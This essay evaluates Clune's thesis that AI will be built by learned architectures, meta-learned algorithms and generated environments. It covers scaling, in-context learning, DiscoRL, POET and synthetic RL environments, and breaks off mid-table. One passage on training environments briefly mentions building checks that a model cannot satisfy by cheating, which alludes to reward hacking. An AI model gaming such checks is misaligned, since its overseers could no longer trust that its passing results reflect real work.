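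The computing power needed for a large search could also be used to train a bigger model. Clune expected that "eventually the computation will exist" to make architecture search routine, as it had for deep learning. More computing power did become available, but developers used most of it to scale up their models. That choice makes sense as long as enlarging a model improves it more predictably than redesigning it.

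The results of a successful search are also easy to copy without repeating the search. So and colleagues recommended that others drop Primer's two changes into their own models. Short convolutions appear in some recent designs, including one from 2026 described in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, though its designers may well have arrived at them independently. Squared ReLU needs no exponentials or divisions, so it would satisfy DeepSeek's request for an activation function that takes less computation. A search of this kind is a source of ideas for human designers, who remain in charge of the design.

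Finally, designers now want things that the early searches didn't measure. Raschka observes that nearly all of K3's new components are existing ones modified to make the model cheaper to run. V4's attention has the same purpose. With a million tokens of input, V4 needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for stored context. New designs also create work for others. LMSYS's engineers had to write special code for K3 because no existing routine could run its expert layers.

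Automated search helped design some language models released in 2025. Nvidia's researchers built the Llama-Nemotron models by starting from Meta's hand-designed Llama models, preparing alternatives to each block that needed less computation, and using a program to choose the combination that best fitted given hardware limits. Liquid AI used architecture search, with measurements on real devices, to design its small LFM2 models for phones and laptops. But in both cases people chose the parts that the search could combine, and neither family competes with the strongest models. DeepSeek's engineers designed V4's architecture themselves, and K3 is, in Raschka's description, a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, whose attention mechanism Zhang and 58 co-authors presented in *Kimi Linear* (2025) as a replacement for the standard kind.

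### Learned knowledge, hand-made machinery

The trend claim covers two levels, and the audit supports it at one and contradicts it at the other. The claim holds for what a system knows. Language models replaced hand-written knowledge with learned knowledge, as learned features had replaced hand-designed ones in vision. Nobody wrote V4's rules of grammar, and a critic who calls language models "hand-designed" without qualification ignores this.

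The other level is the machinery that does the learning, and there the critic is right. In 2019 Clune could point to record-setting image networks that automated searches had found. The strongest language models of 2026 use an architecture that people invented in 2017 and have modified by hand ever since. At least among leading systems, the trend toward automated design at this level has reversed, which is worse for Clune than a delay.

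A defender of the thesis can answer that reversals happen, since neural networks themselves fell out of favour more than once before 2012. The defender can also point to V4's adjustable skip connections, to Swish and to Olmo 3's data proportions, which a fitted model helped to set. These are real but modest examples of learning and search contributing to a model's design. In each case people specified the form and let a program choose the values within it, as they had in machine learning since long before Clune wrote, and he was predicting something stronger. The improvements that AI agents now find by writing code could change this assessment, but that is a different mechanism from the searches he pointed to.

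### One simple recipe and more computing power

The same evidence can also be read to mean that the machinery didn't need to be learned. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* names search and learning as two general methods that keep improving as computing power grows. It recommends that researchers build in only methods that can make discoveries about the world, not the discoveries people have already made. Yet the modern vision networks he praises for discarding hand-made features still use convolution, a structure that people designed. His argument against hand-made knowledge therefore leaves room for some hand-made machinery. V4's architecture is consistent with that, though its training text is harder to reconcile with it.

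Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published in 2020 soon after OpenAI's GPT-3, applies the idea directly to language models and distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, which is close to Clune's manual path, researchers still have to invent the modules of a mind one at a time, and computing power mainly helps them search for those modules. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as one based on attention, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps the network do its training task. Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3, which was largely an enlarged GPT-2 but could do things GPT-2 couldn't.

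If the strong version is right, most of V4's hand-made parts should be a kind of discount, saving computation without being essential to what the model can do. Some of the best evidence for this comes, oddly enough, from architecture search. So and colleagues trained several designs at sizes from 23 million to 385 million parameters and found that, for each, the loss $l$ fell with training computation $c$ roughly as

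$$l=a\,c^{-k}$$

The designs had different values of $a$ but about the same $k$, so their lines on a logarithmic plot are roughly parallel. A better design therefore reaches any given loss with a fixed fraction of the computation that a worse one needs. On this evidence, choosing a better design from among these architectures has about the same effect as increasing the computation by a constant factor.

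This argument is good but limited in range. The largest of those models was more than four thousand times smaller than V4, and all of them were Transformers or close relatives, so the result can't show that any reasonable architecture would do. Savings in computation also matter when a model would otherwise be too expensive to run. Without compressed attention, a context of a million tokens might be technically possible but commercially pointless. Still, the result explains why developers haven't felt much need for learned architectures. Good engineers can often find a twofold gain themselves, and if they can't, next year's computing budget may make up for it.

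On the scaling reading, Clune is right that assembling hundreds of parts is unnecessary but wrong that an outer loop has to search for the machinery. This gives him little of the credit he would want, though he could use the unification clause to claim more.

### Does the recipe unify?

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is an unusually direct attempt to simplify how models are trained. It argues that the separate stages of training are kept out of habit. Pretraining and training on examples already use the same rule, and reinforcement learning looks like the exception.

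The exception disappears with a little algebra. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let the reward $r(x,y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The chance of success on the problem is $p_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Improving the logarithm of that chance means following the gradient

$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

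The right-hand side is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's correct answers, which is exactly the update for ordinary training on those answers. In practice, a program might sample 16 answers and find 4 correct. It gives each correct answer a weight of 4 and each wrong one a weight of 0, then adds them to the same training data as web pages and worked examples. The same update rule applies to all of this data, and the stages of training become choices about which data to include at a given time.

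Song and colleagues tested this by training a 124-million-parameter model on logic puzzles. They mixed worked solutions into the end of pretraining and into reinforcement learning instead of using them in a separate stage. The best mixed runs were more accurate than the best staged runs, including on puzzles larger than any in training, and mixing during pretraining preserved more of the model's general ability. Staged training was still better at some intermediate computing budgets.

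The benefits were less consistent with a 0.76-billion-parameter model and real mathematics problems. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed, and accuracy in coding fell as the share of other data rose. But when the researchers later trained these models on coding, all the models that had been trained on mixed data ended up ahead of the one trained in stages.

This work is encouraging but incomplete evidence for the unification clause. It merges several hand-made learning rules into one by showing that they were already nearly the same, which resembles the unifications in physics that Clune had in mind. The rest of the audit is unchanged, and people still design the attention, the skip connections and the optimizer. Song and colleagues say that the central design problem is now which data to use, in what proportions and when, and that their experiments don't identify a generally best mixture.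 They also say that adapting a finished model to a new task will still need its own stage. Their experiments ran at a scale thousands of times smaller than V4's, and nobody has yet shown that a single rule works at V4's scale.

Clune's clause has two conditions, that the parts be few and that "everything is being learned" from them. Language models come reasonably close to meeting the first. Without the discounts, perhaps half a dozen ideas remain: attention, skip connections, normalisation, a gradient-based optimizer, prediction of the next token and reward for correct answers. Language models fail the second condition because people still choose those ideas and assemble the data. A defender who invokes the clause is therefore claiming validation only for the half of the trend claim that Clune shared with Sutton and Branwen. Clune quoted the observation that learning the learning algorithm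 shifts a researcher's work towards designing environments, and asked why anyone should stop there. The single-algorithm result also shifts the work towards designing environments, but its algorithm was not learned.

### The case that people will write the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, predicted much of this in 2021. In his LessWrong post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), he expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves, with automated search at most filling in some of its settings. He was arguing against the view that an outer loop, analogous to evolution, would find the algorithm that does the thinking and learning. In his account, engineers do evolution's job, and the trained model corresponds to a brain after a lifetime of learning.

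One of his reasons is efficiency. Chips and their software run an algorithm fast only when people understand its structure well enough to optimise it. If a search produces a learning procedure inside a network's activity, the network has to carry it out through layers of general-purpose arithmetic, and a version an engineer wrote directly would run much faster. In AlphaZero, for example, DeepMind's programmers wrote the look-ahead search as ordinary code and trained a network only to judge positions. Another difficulty is that the outer loop has to run many inner lifetimes, which is the same problem as with the 250 training runs.

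This argument applies to any outer loop that has to discover a learning algorithm, whether the loop uses evolution or gradients. The audit also matches his forecast closely. People wrote V4's architecture and the learning rule that trains it, and search chose a few settings.

The best reply is that people wrote the learning rule, gradient descent, but nobody wrote the procedure by which a trained language model learns from examples in its prompt. On this view pretraining is the outer loop, and people had to write only that loop, which is all Clune asked of them. Byrnes's efficiency argument then looks weaker, since developers find this slow form of learning, buried inside the model, useful enough to rely on every day. But the reply works only if learning from a prompt is learning in the full sense, and not just recall of tasks that appeared in the model's training text.

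## Whether in-context learning is the meta-learning the thesis called for

In-context learning is a model's improvement at a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a prompt might pair *lamp* with *pmel*, *stone* with *inuts* and *river* with *rivor*, then end with *candle*. This invented code spells each word backwards and moves every vowel one step along a, e, i, o, u, so the next entry should be *ildnec*. A strong model can get this right, even though probably nobody has written down this code before.

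Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $(x_i,y_i)$ for the example pairs. The answer for a new word $x$ comes from

$$p_\theta(y\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x)$$

The model can't infer what to do with *candle* from a prompt with no examples ($k=0$), but it can from a prompt with three, and $\theta$ is the same in both cases. If the user starts a new conversation without the examples, the model again can't infer the task.

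Simple recall can't explain this, since the model has no stored copy of the code. But its training data includes many words spelled backwards and the order of the vowels, so it mostly has to find which familiar operations fit. A person solving the puzzle would also rely on knowing the alphabet. The example shows some learning, but it doesn't show whether a model could learn something built from unfamiliar pieces.

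### A slow outer loop and a fast inner one

Clune sorted the meta-learning research of 2019 into two families. The first keeps an ordinary learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, and searches for starting weights that let it learn a new task in a few steps, with MAML as the best-known method. The second trains a recurrent network on many tasks until the network's activity carries out a learning algorithm, as in the frozen-weight experiments at DeepMind and OpenAI. On simple tasks, those networks learned to balance trying new things against sticking with what had worked. Clune liked the second family because it resembles evolution, and because a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, so training might find a better learning algorithm than any people have written.

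Language models fit the recurrent family rather well. Pretraining takes weeks and produces a model that can learn from a prompt in seconds, using a procedure nobody wrote. A Transformer isn't recurrent, but attention gives it access to its earlier activations, which serve the same purpose as a recurrent network's memory. Language models also somewhat resemble MAML, since pretraining gives developers a starting point from which post-training needs far less data.

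The obvious mismatch is that the DeepMind and OpenAI teams set out to train a learner, while a language model's developers train it to predict the next token. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) write in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model learns from examples "without being explicitly pretrained to learn".

The mismatch is smaller in the mathematics than in the intentions. The pretraining loss adds up the errors at every position in a document. A model that quickly picks up a document's peculiarities, such as an odd abbreviation or the name of a minor character, will predict the rest of it better and get a lower loss. If the document happens to be a list of labelled examples, the loss on the labels becomes

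$$-\sum_{k}\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k)$$

which is the standard objective for training a network to learn from labelled examples. So ordinary pretraining contains a meta-learning objective, mixed in with everything else.

The practice tasks are a bigger difference. Clune asked how narrow their range should be and whether it should widen over time. For language models, the range is whatever human text contains, which is enormous, and the people who wrote that text weren't thinking about machine learning.

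### What happens between the examples and the answer

One account treats in-context learning as inference about what kind of document the model is reading. Xie and colleagues start from the fact that a document tends to hang together over a long stretch. A biography stays a biography, so a model that has worked out the kind of text predicts the next word better. A prompt full of examples is an odd sort of document, but the examples share a hidden concept, and the model can infer it in the same way. If $c$ ranges over the possible concepts,

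$$p(y\mid x,\text{prompt})=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\;p(c\mid \text{prompt})$$

This applies Bayes' theorem within a single prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model considers two readings of a list of word pairs: the second word copies the first, with a prior probability of 99%, or reverses it, with a prior probability of 1%. The pair *lamp* and *pmal* has a probability of 0.9 under reversal and 0.001 under copying, where it could only be a typing error. After this one pair, the probability of reversal rises from 1% to 90%. After a second such pair, the odds are about 8,000 to 1. A few examples can have a large effect because they only have to pick out a possibility that the model already considers.

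To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial data set whose hidden concepts they controlled, and trained networks on it. Both Transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, learned from examples in their prompts. Larger models did this better than smaller ones even when both predicted the training text equally well. As with real language models, the order of the examples mattered, and a model sometimes did better with no examples at all. An ideal learner wouldn't behave this way when the order carries no information, so these networks were only approximating good inference.

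Later researchers extended the Bayesian account in several directions, which *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, brings together. In one study, Transformers came close to the ideal Bayesian prediction even for kinds of function that were missing from their training. In another, researchers divided the error into a part that comes from meta-learning and a part that comes from the task at hand. When the text comes from one of $N$ possible sources and the prompt is $\tau$ tokens long, they showed that the in-context error is at most

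$$\frac{\log N}{\tau}$$

With a million possible sources and a thousand tokens, the bound is only about 0.014, and with a trillion sources it only doubles. Picking out one possibility from a trillion, many of them combinations that nobody ever wrote down, is hard to tell apart from learning, even if the model is only recalling something it already knows.

The other main account is that the network runs something like gradient descent while it reads the prompt. The simplest case shows how this could work. Let the examples be pairs of numbers in which each $y$ is some unknown multiple $w$ of $x$. Start with $w=0$ and measure the error as $\tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w=\eta\sum_i x_i y_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

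$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x)$$

The formula multiplies the new input by each earlier input, then adds up the earlier answers weighted by those products. A simplified attention layer computes the same thing. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the learning rate is 0.2, then $w=0.2\times(2+8)=2$, and the prediction for 3 is 6. The layer has done one step of learning without changing its own weights.

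Showing that a Transformer does this is harder than showing that one could. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives such a construction, then examines Transformers trained on prediction tasks and reports compelling evidence that training arrives at it. The paper describes the result as "effectively meta-learning a learning algorithm", which is close to Clune's wording for his second pillar, but it offers the extension to language models as a hypothesis. Language models use a more complicated form of attention, which *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) likens to a kernel smoother, a method that averages earlier answers and gives more weight to those from more similar cases.

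The two accounts can both be true. In a problem like the one with multiples, if the possible values of $w$ follow a bell curve, gradient descent with a mild pull towards zero reaches the same answer as Bayesian inference. The Bayesian account describes which answer a good learner should reach, and gradient descent is one way of reaching it. Neither account has been shown to explain everything a large model does with a long prompt. *The Bayesian Reflex*, from May 2026, still proposes comparing Transformers with exact Bayesian predictions on small and moderate problems to find out what they do.

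### Which training data produce a learner

If in-context learning was not an explicit training goal, something in the data must have produced it. Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind investigated this in 2022 using sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. They varied how the characters were distributed and checked whether a Transformer learned a new character from the input sequence or relied on labels stored in its weights.

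Learning from the sequence emerged when the data were bursty, meaning that a character appeared several times in one sequence and rarely elsewhere. A large number of rare characters also helped. Language has both properties. A surname may recur throughout one news story and never appear again, so it is useful to learn it from the story itself. When the data had few characters, spread evenly, the network memorised them instead. With frequencies skewed roughly as they are in natural language, it could both memorise characters and learn from the sequence. Recurrent networks failed to learn from context in these experiments, although LSTMs had managed it on GINC, so how much the architecture matters seems to depend on the task.

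Louis Kirsch and colleagues studied the same question, also in 2022, by deliberately training Transformers to learn from examples. They made many tasks from one set of digit images by randomly scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, but networks with enough capacity trained on thousands found a general way of learning from labelled images, which also worked on kinds of image they had not seen in training.

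Meta-learning depends on similar conditions whether it is planned or accidental. A network learns to learn when there are too many tasks to memorise and each one lasts long enough to be worth learning. Kirsch's team had to create that variety artificially, while in pretraining it comes from the web. This supports Clune's 2019 explanation of meta-learning, that training on a distribution of tasks makes a system a better learner. It also means that much of the credit for in-context learning belongs to the text.

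In 2023 Aaditya Singh, Chan and colleagues trained on the handwritten-character tasks for much longer and found that in-context learning often appeared and then faded, even as the training loss kept falling. The network had gradually replaced it with knowledge stored in its weights. In a 2025 follow-up, they found that the replacement was a hybrid that still used the context to narrow down the answer and shared some internal mechanisms with in-context learning. So the conditions from 2022 explain how in-context learning can arise, but they don't guarantee that it lasts. Language models have kept the ability, perhaps because the web keeps supplying rare items, but that is a guess, and a developer who needed the ability to be dependable would want a more reliable way to preserve it.

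### A learning rule found on purpose

In deliberate meta-learning, researchers design the outer loop to produce a learning algorithm. The strongest example is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. People normally write it as equations. The DeepMind team used a second network instead, the meta-network, which reads the agent's predictions and rewards and produces the targets that the agent's network should move towards. Let $\eta$ now stand for the meta-network's weights, $\theta$ for an agent's weights, and $J$ for the reward that the agent goes on to earn. In simplified form, with $\beta$ as the size of the outer step,

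$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+U_\eta(\theta_t,\text{experience}),\qquad \eta\leftarrow\eta+\beta\,\nabla_\eta J(\theta_{T})$$

The left-hand update is the inner loop, in which an agent learns a game. The right-hand update is the outer loop, which estimates how a small change to the rule would have improved the agents and changes the rule accordingly. The rule starts out random. A large population of agents trains under it, each in its own environment, and the team averages what it learns from them. The agents also make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, so the outer loop can determine how to use them. Some of these predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards.

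The team discovered the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two unseen collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They discovered Disco103 on all 103 games in the three collections, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which have very different screens and controls. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or matched the best existing methods on a range of these benchmarks, and that the rule improved as they added more environments. Some of the same researchers had published a forerunner, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, in 2020, when it was still an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. They discovered that earlier rule in simple settings such as grid worlds.

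Discovery took a lot of compute and data by the standards of game-playing research. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, and Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form. Octave Gaspard, an independent researcher, wanted to know whether the human-designed games were necessary. GREMLIN generates games from random neural networks, which determine how the game's state changes and what earns a reward. Gaspard kept sixteen games in which learning clearly helped, and used them to train a new rule with about 225 million steps of play.

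Gaspard then trained small agents from scratch on six familiar games, with five agents per method and 4 million steps each. DQN, the comparison method, is a hand-designed algorithm DeepMind introduced in the 2010s. The numbers are average scores, and higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
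| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's rule improved on its untrained starting point in all six games, so a rule can learn something useful from random worlds. It still lost to DQN in all six. More strikingly, Disco103 lost to DQN in four. The conditions were hard on Disco103, because DeepMind had discovered it with larger networks that learned from images over at least 20 million steps. Still, a general learning algorithm should work under different conditions, and Disco103's results were uneven.

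Other tests in 2026 also gave mixed results. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) found that Disco103 worked in a simple catching game across rewards that differed by a factor of a million. The range shrank to a factor of a thousand when Luo kept wiping the internal memory that the rule carries from one update to the next. So Disco103 had learned to adjust to the scale of the rewards, a refinement that human designers usually add by hand. But its apparent advantage over DQN at recovering from reversed controls disappeared once Luo gave both methods the same amount of stored experience.

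*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests the Disco103 rule in games for cooperating agents, although DeepMind had discovered it with agents learning alone. In the cooking game Overcooked, the hand-designed method MAPPO scored about 18 with its training partner but only 3 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103 scored about 10 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, Disco103 beat MAPPO only after the researchers made training eight times longer.

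Developers of leading language models don't appear to use a discovered rule of this kind. Luo names PPO and GRPO, the method in DeepSeek's recipe, as the usual choices for language models, and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) adds RLOO. People designed all three. The objective that these methods pursue is also a human design. A common form replaces the reward $r$ with

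$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term measures how far the model has drifted from the version that entered this stage, and people set $\lambda$ to decide how much drift to allow. Companies that keep their recipes secret could be doing something else, but nothing they have published suggests it.

The computation required is one probable reason. The outer loop has to work out how a change in the rule affects an agent many updates later, and Oh and colleagues needed several special techniques to fit this into memory even for game-playing networks. A model with a trillion parameters would make it far harder. An agent in these games also chooses among only a few moves at a time, while a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens and may get a single reward at the end of a long answer. Nobody has shown that a rule discovered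 on Atari would work well in that setting.

An approach that needs less compute is to have a language model propose changes to the code of an existing algorithm. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this for three hand-designed methods on simulated robots, driving and simple control tasks. The evolved programs beat their starting points in all 26 comparisons, with a median gain of 39.8% for a method called SAC. When the search began from stronger public versions of SAC, the median gain fell to 2.6%. Much of the larger gain evidently came from making up for a weak starting point, a common problem in this kind of research. None of the tasks involved training a language model.

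### How much credit the thesis gets

In a 2023 interview, Clune called GPT "an amazing meta-learner". On the vindicating reading, the second pillar was achieved early, because a simple outer process, applied to a vast range of tasks, produced a fast learner whose learning algorithm no person wrote. The experiments support this as a description. Even if the Bayesian account is better, the network has acquired a general procedure for using evidence, which it applies to codes and formats that nobody anticipated.

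Clune also described in-context learning as one of the great surprises of the GPT approach. This weakens the case for crediting his thesis, because people aren't usually surprised by what they predicted. He added that a system able to do science, running its own experiments and learning from them, would probably benefit from more advanced meta-learning than human data alone provides. So in 2023 he regarded in-context learning as welcome but partial progress on the second pillar.

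One objection is that what a model learns from a prompt disappears with the prompt. The code for *candle* is gone in the next conversation, however many times the user teaches it. It helps if an agent can write notes to a file and read them back, but the model has to learn from the notes again each time. Sutton calls for systems that keep learning from experience partly because of this limitation.

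The objection doesn't show that in-context learning isn't meta-learning, because it would also rule out the recurrent networks in the 2019 paper, whose weights didn't change within a lifetime either. Clune noted this and treated it as a limitation to overcome. He described networks whose connections strengthen with use, so they can store what they learn, and others in which some neurons switch learning on and off elsewhere in the network, so a new skill doesn't overwrite an old one. One such system learned 600 tasks in sequence. Language models have the version of the second pillar that he was already trying to improve in 2019.

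DiscoRL's inner loop changes the agent's weights, so the agent retains what it learns, but the learning rule has only been shown to work in games. Language models, by contrast, can learn almost anything that fits in a prompt but retain none of it. Nothing in the published recipes for leading models combines that breadth with lasting learning. The lasting learning in these models still comes from gradient descent and rules such as GRPO, all written by people, so the trend claim has not yet come true for the learning algorithm.

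The other objection is that in-context learning arose by accident, which makes it poor evidence for Clune's plan. Clune wanted researchers to work on meta-learning directly, but the people who built language models worked on predicting text and got a better general-purpose learner than the meta-learning researchers did. With hindsight, someone deciding in 2019 where to spend money on the second pillar would have done better to fund a larger language model.

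A decent reply is that evolution had no plan to produce a learner either, and next-token prediction on human text could be another simple process that produces one under the right conditions. Gwern Branwen's description of OpenAI's bet also shows that some people saw the connection with meta-learning early.

In-context learning is good evidence that a learning algorithm can emerge from training without anyone writing it, and over a far wider range of tasks than the experiments Clune could cite in 2019. It is weak evidence that researchers needed to aim for one, and if anything it suggests they didn't. The case for deliberately pursuing meta-learning rests on abilities that pretraining hasn't produced by accident, above all lasting learning. There, the deliberate work has so far produced a rule that is impressive on Atari but still loses to DQN on LunarLander.

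## Who makes the training tasks

DeepMind discovered its DiscoRL rule using 103 video games, all designed by people. Under the third pillar, an algorithm would design the training environments too. Clune expected more "history-making discoveries" from this pillar than from the other two. He bet that finding general principles for making good learning environments would be easier than writing a whole curriculum by hand.

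Clune described two approaches. In the target-task approach, researchers pick a final test and search for training tasks that prepare a learner for it, as the generative teaching network did with handwritten digits. In the open-ended approach, an algorithm keeps producing new environments, along with learners that can cope with them, until general AI appears among the learners. Clune preferred the open-ended approach for very ambitious goals because nobody can see in advance which intermediate tasks will matter. Someone who tried to invent the microwave oven by rewarding devices that heated food slightly faster would never have funded the radar research that produced the technology.

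### POET's obstacle courses

POET was a first step in the open-ended direction, which Clune took at Uber with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. A simulated robot with two legs and four motors walks across a two-dimensional landscape. A short list of numbers describes each course, including the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) sets out the procedure, which starts with flat ground and a robot controlled by a random neural network:

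1. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET copies the course and randomly changes some of its numbers.
2. POET tries the existing robots on the new course and discards it if it is too hard or too easy for them. Among the courses that survive, it prefers those least like the ones it has already made.
3. A copy of the robot that scores best on the new course moves in and starts practising there, while the original carries on where it was.
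4. At regular intervals POET also tries every robot on the others' courses, and replaces any resident that a visitor beats.

The robots improve through a method called evolution strategies. POET makes $n$ slightly altered copies of a robot's weights $\theta$, adding random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each, and records the score $E$ that each copy earns. It then moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well:

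$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Each robot can practise separately, so the researchers could spread one run over 256 processor cores.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues report that POET solved courses that neither direct training nor a single-path curriculum could solve, and that moving robots between courses was essential. In one case, a robot learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee. This worked well enough that small changes to its gait made it worse. A copy of the robot, on a course with low stumps, had to stand up to get over them. When POET moved the copy back to flat ground, it beat the original.

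POET still described each course with a few hand-picked numbers. These can represent only a limited range of obstacles, so the algorithm eventually runs out of new ones, as Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Enhanced POET*. The same numbers determined which courses counted as novel, so a researcher using POET for anything other than walking would have had to design a new measure of novelty.

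The enhanced version addresses both problems. A small neural network draws the landscape and can produce far more intricate shapes than a list of stump heights can. To measure novelty, POET now ranks all its robots by how well they do on a course and compares the ranking with those from other courses. A robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among tall stumps. If a new course reshuffles the ranking, it probably poses a new kind of problem. This measure uses nothing specific to stumps or even to walking. Wang and colleagues report that the new version created and solved many courses that other methods couldn't solve.

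All of those courses were still terrain for the robot to walk across. The researchers had written the physics and the reward, which gave points for moving forward and took away 100 for a fall. However strange the terrain got, no course could require the robot to open a door or play chess, two of Clune's examples of what POET couldn't express.

### Darwin Complete encodings

An encoding is the language in which an algorithm describes environments. Clune called an encoding Darwin Complete if it can express any possible learning environment, by analogy with a Turing Complete computer, which can run any program. His own candidate was a neural network that generates the environment. If recurrent, it could in principle produce anything from a set of labelled images to a virtual world with sound, touch and smell. Researchers have since tried two other candidates, computer code and models that generate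 video in response to a player's actions.

If a generator can express every environment, it is harder to find a useful one, because almost all of them would be worthless to a learner. Clune suggested that people might have to narrow the search, for instance by allowing only worlds that obey our physics. He wrote that he did not have an answer to the deeper problem of what to reward the generator for.

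His best suggestion was to count an environment as useful if learners from earlier environments mastered it faster than a beginner would, and if they still had something to learn there. The first condition should exclude puzzles that are difficult but arbitrary, because experience elsewhere wouldn't help with them. The second generalizes POET's rule about difficulty. Neither condition tests whether the skill is worth having.

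### Tasks that come from people

Developers of language models have so far mostly avoided the problem by using tasks that people provide. Each pretraining document is a long series of prediction tasks, and the full training set contains trillions of them. Clune compared an algorithm that invents a curriculum with people writing one by hand. Human text fits neither description, because people wrote it for other purposes, such as reporting news or programming computers. Clune underestimated how much of the curriculum already existed in such text.

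Reinforcement learning needs something more like POET's courses. An environment for a language model has a starting state, a set of actions the model may take and a check on the result. For example, it might be a copy of an online shop's office software, with the instruction to refund a customer whom the shop charged twice. When the model finishes, a program checks the shop's database to confirm that exactly one refund went out. The instruction is easy to write, but it takes longer to build a convincing copy of the software and a check that the model can't satisfy by cheating.

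Developers build some of these environments and buy others. By 2025 several start-ups, including Mechanize, were selling them to the leading laboratories, and data-labelling companies were starting to sell them too. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Building training tasks by hand is an unusually pure form of the manual path. For example, developers decide that a model should be good at accounting, hire accountants to describe the work, and pay programmers to turn the descriptions into exercises. The cost grows with the number of skills, so developers have a strong reason to automate whatever they can.

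### Tasks that models write and people filter

Much of that automation uses the models themselves. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading open model released in December 2025 and a predecessor of V4, engineers used a program based on a language model to build more than 1,800 practice environments, each with its own tools and tasks. They kept only tasks that a model could solve at least once in a hundred attempts. This is the half of POET's filter that removes tasks that are too hard.

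Another common method is to break something that already works. SWE-smith, a 2025 project by John Yang and colleagues, used programs and language models to insert bugs into 128 existing, human-written software projects, which produced about 50,000 repair exercises. People had also written tests for each project, so an inserted bug counted only if it made a test fail, and a repair counted if the tests passed again.

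Synthetic environments can train agents about as well as real ones. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds imitation apps, with code to check each task, for training agents that operate a screen. When tested on real apps, agents trained on the imitations succeeded 42.28% of the time and agents trained on the real apps 40.94%, compared with about 37% for the model without this training. The researchers attribute the imitations' small lead to noise in real-world training. However, the percentages match what a test of 149 tasks would give, which would make the lead only two tasks, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie. Equal performance would still benefit anyone paying for environments, because imitations are easy to reset and run in thousands of copies.

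In all three cases, people chose the field (office work, software repair or app use), and models or programs generated the exercises within it. Producing enough exercises for this kind of work is largely a solved problem, as long as a program can check whether the result is right.

### Tasks that the learner sets itself

In a stricter form of automation, the learner invents its own exercises. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, trains one language model both to write exercises and to solve them. The model writes a short Python program with an input, and the computer runs it to get the output. The model then has to find one of these three parts from the other two, by predicting the output, finding an input that would give a certain output, or writing a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, so nobody has to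 supply an answer key.

The teacher earns a reward too. If the student solves a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts at a task, the teacher receives

$$r_{\text{teacher}}=\begin{cases}1-\bar r & \text{if } \bar r>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \bar r=0\end{cases}$$

A task therefore earns no reward if the student always solves it or never solves it, and 0.875 if the student solves it once in eight attempts. This reward expresses POET's filter as an equation. POET only discarded tasks that failed the filter, whereas the model here learns to make tasks that pass it.

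Other researchers soon varied the design. R-Zero, from Chengsong Huang and colleagues at Tencent, uses separate copies of a model as teacher and student, and they work on mathematics questions in ordinary language. The teacher's reward is highest when the student gets a question right half the time. No program can be run to check the answers, so R-Zero treats the student's most common answer as correct. In Self-play SWE-RL, published by researchers at Meta in December 2025, a model inserts bugs into real software and then learns to repair them.

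| Method | Starting model | What decides if an answer is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
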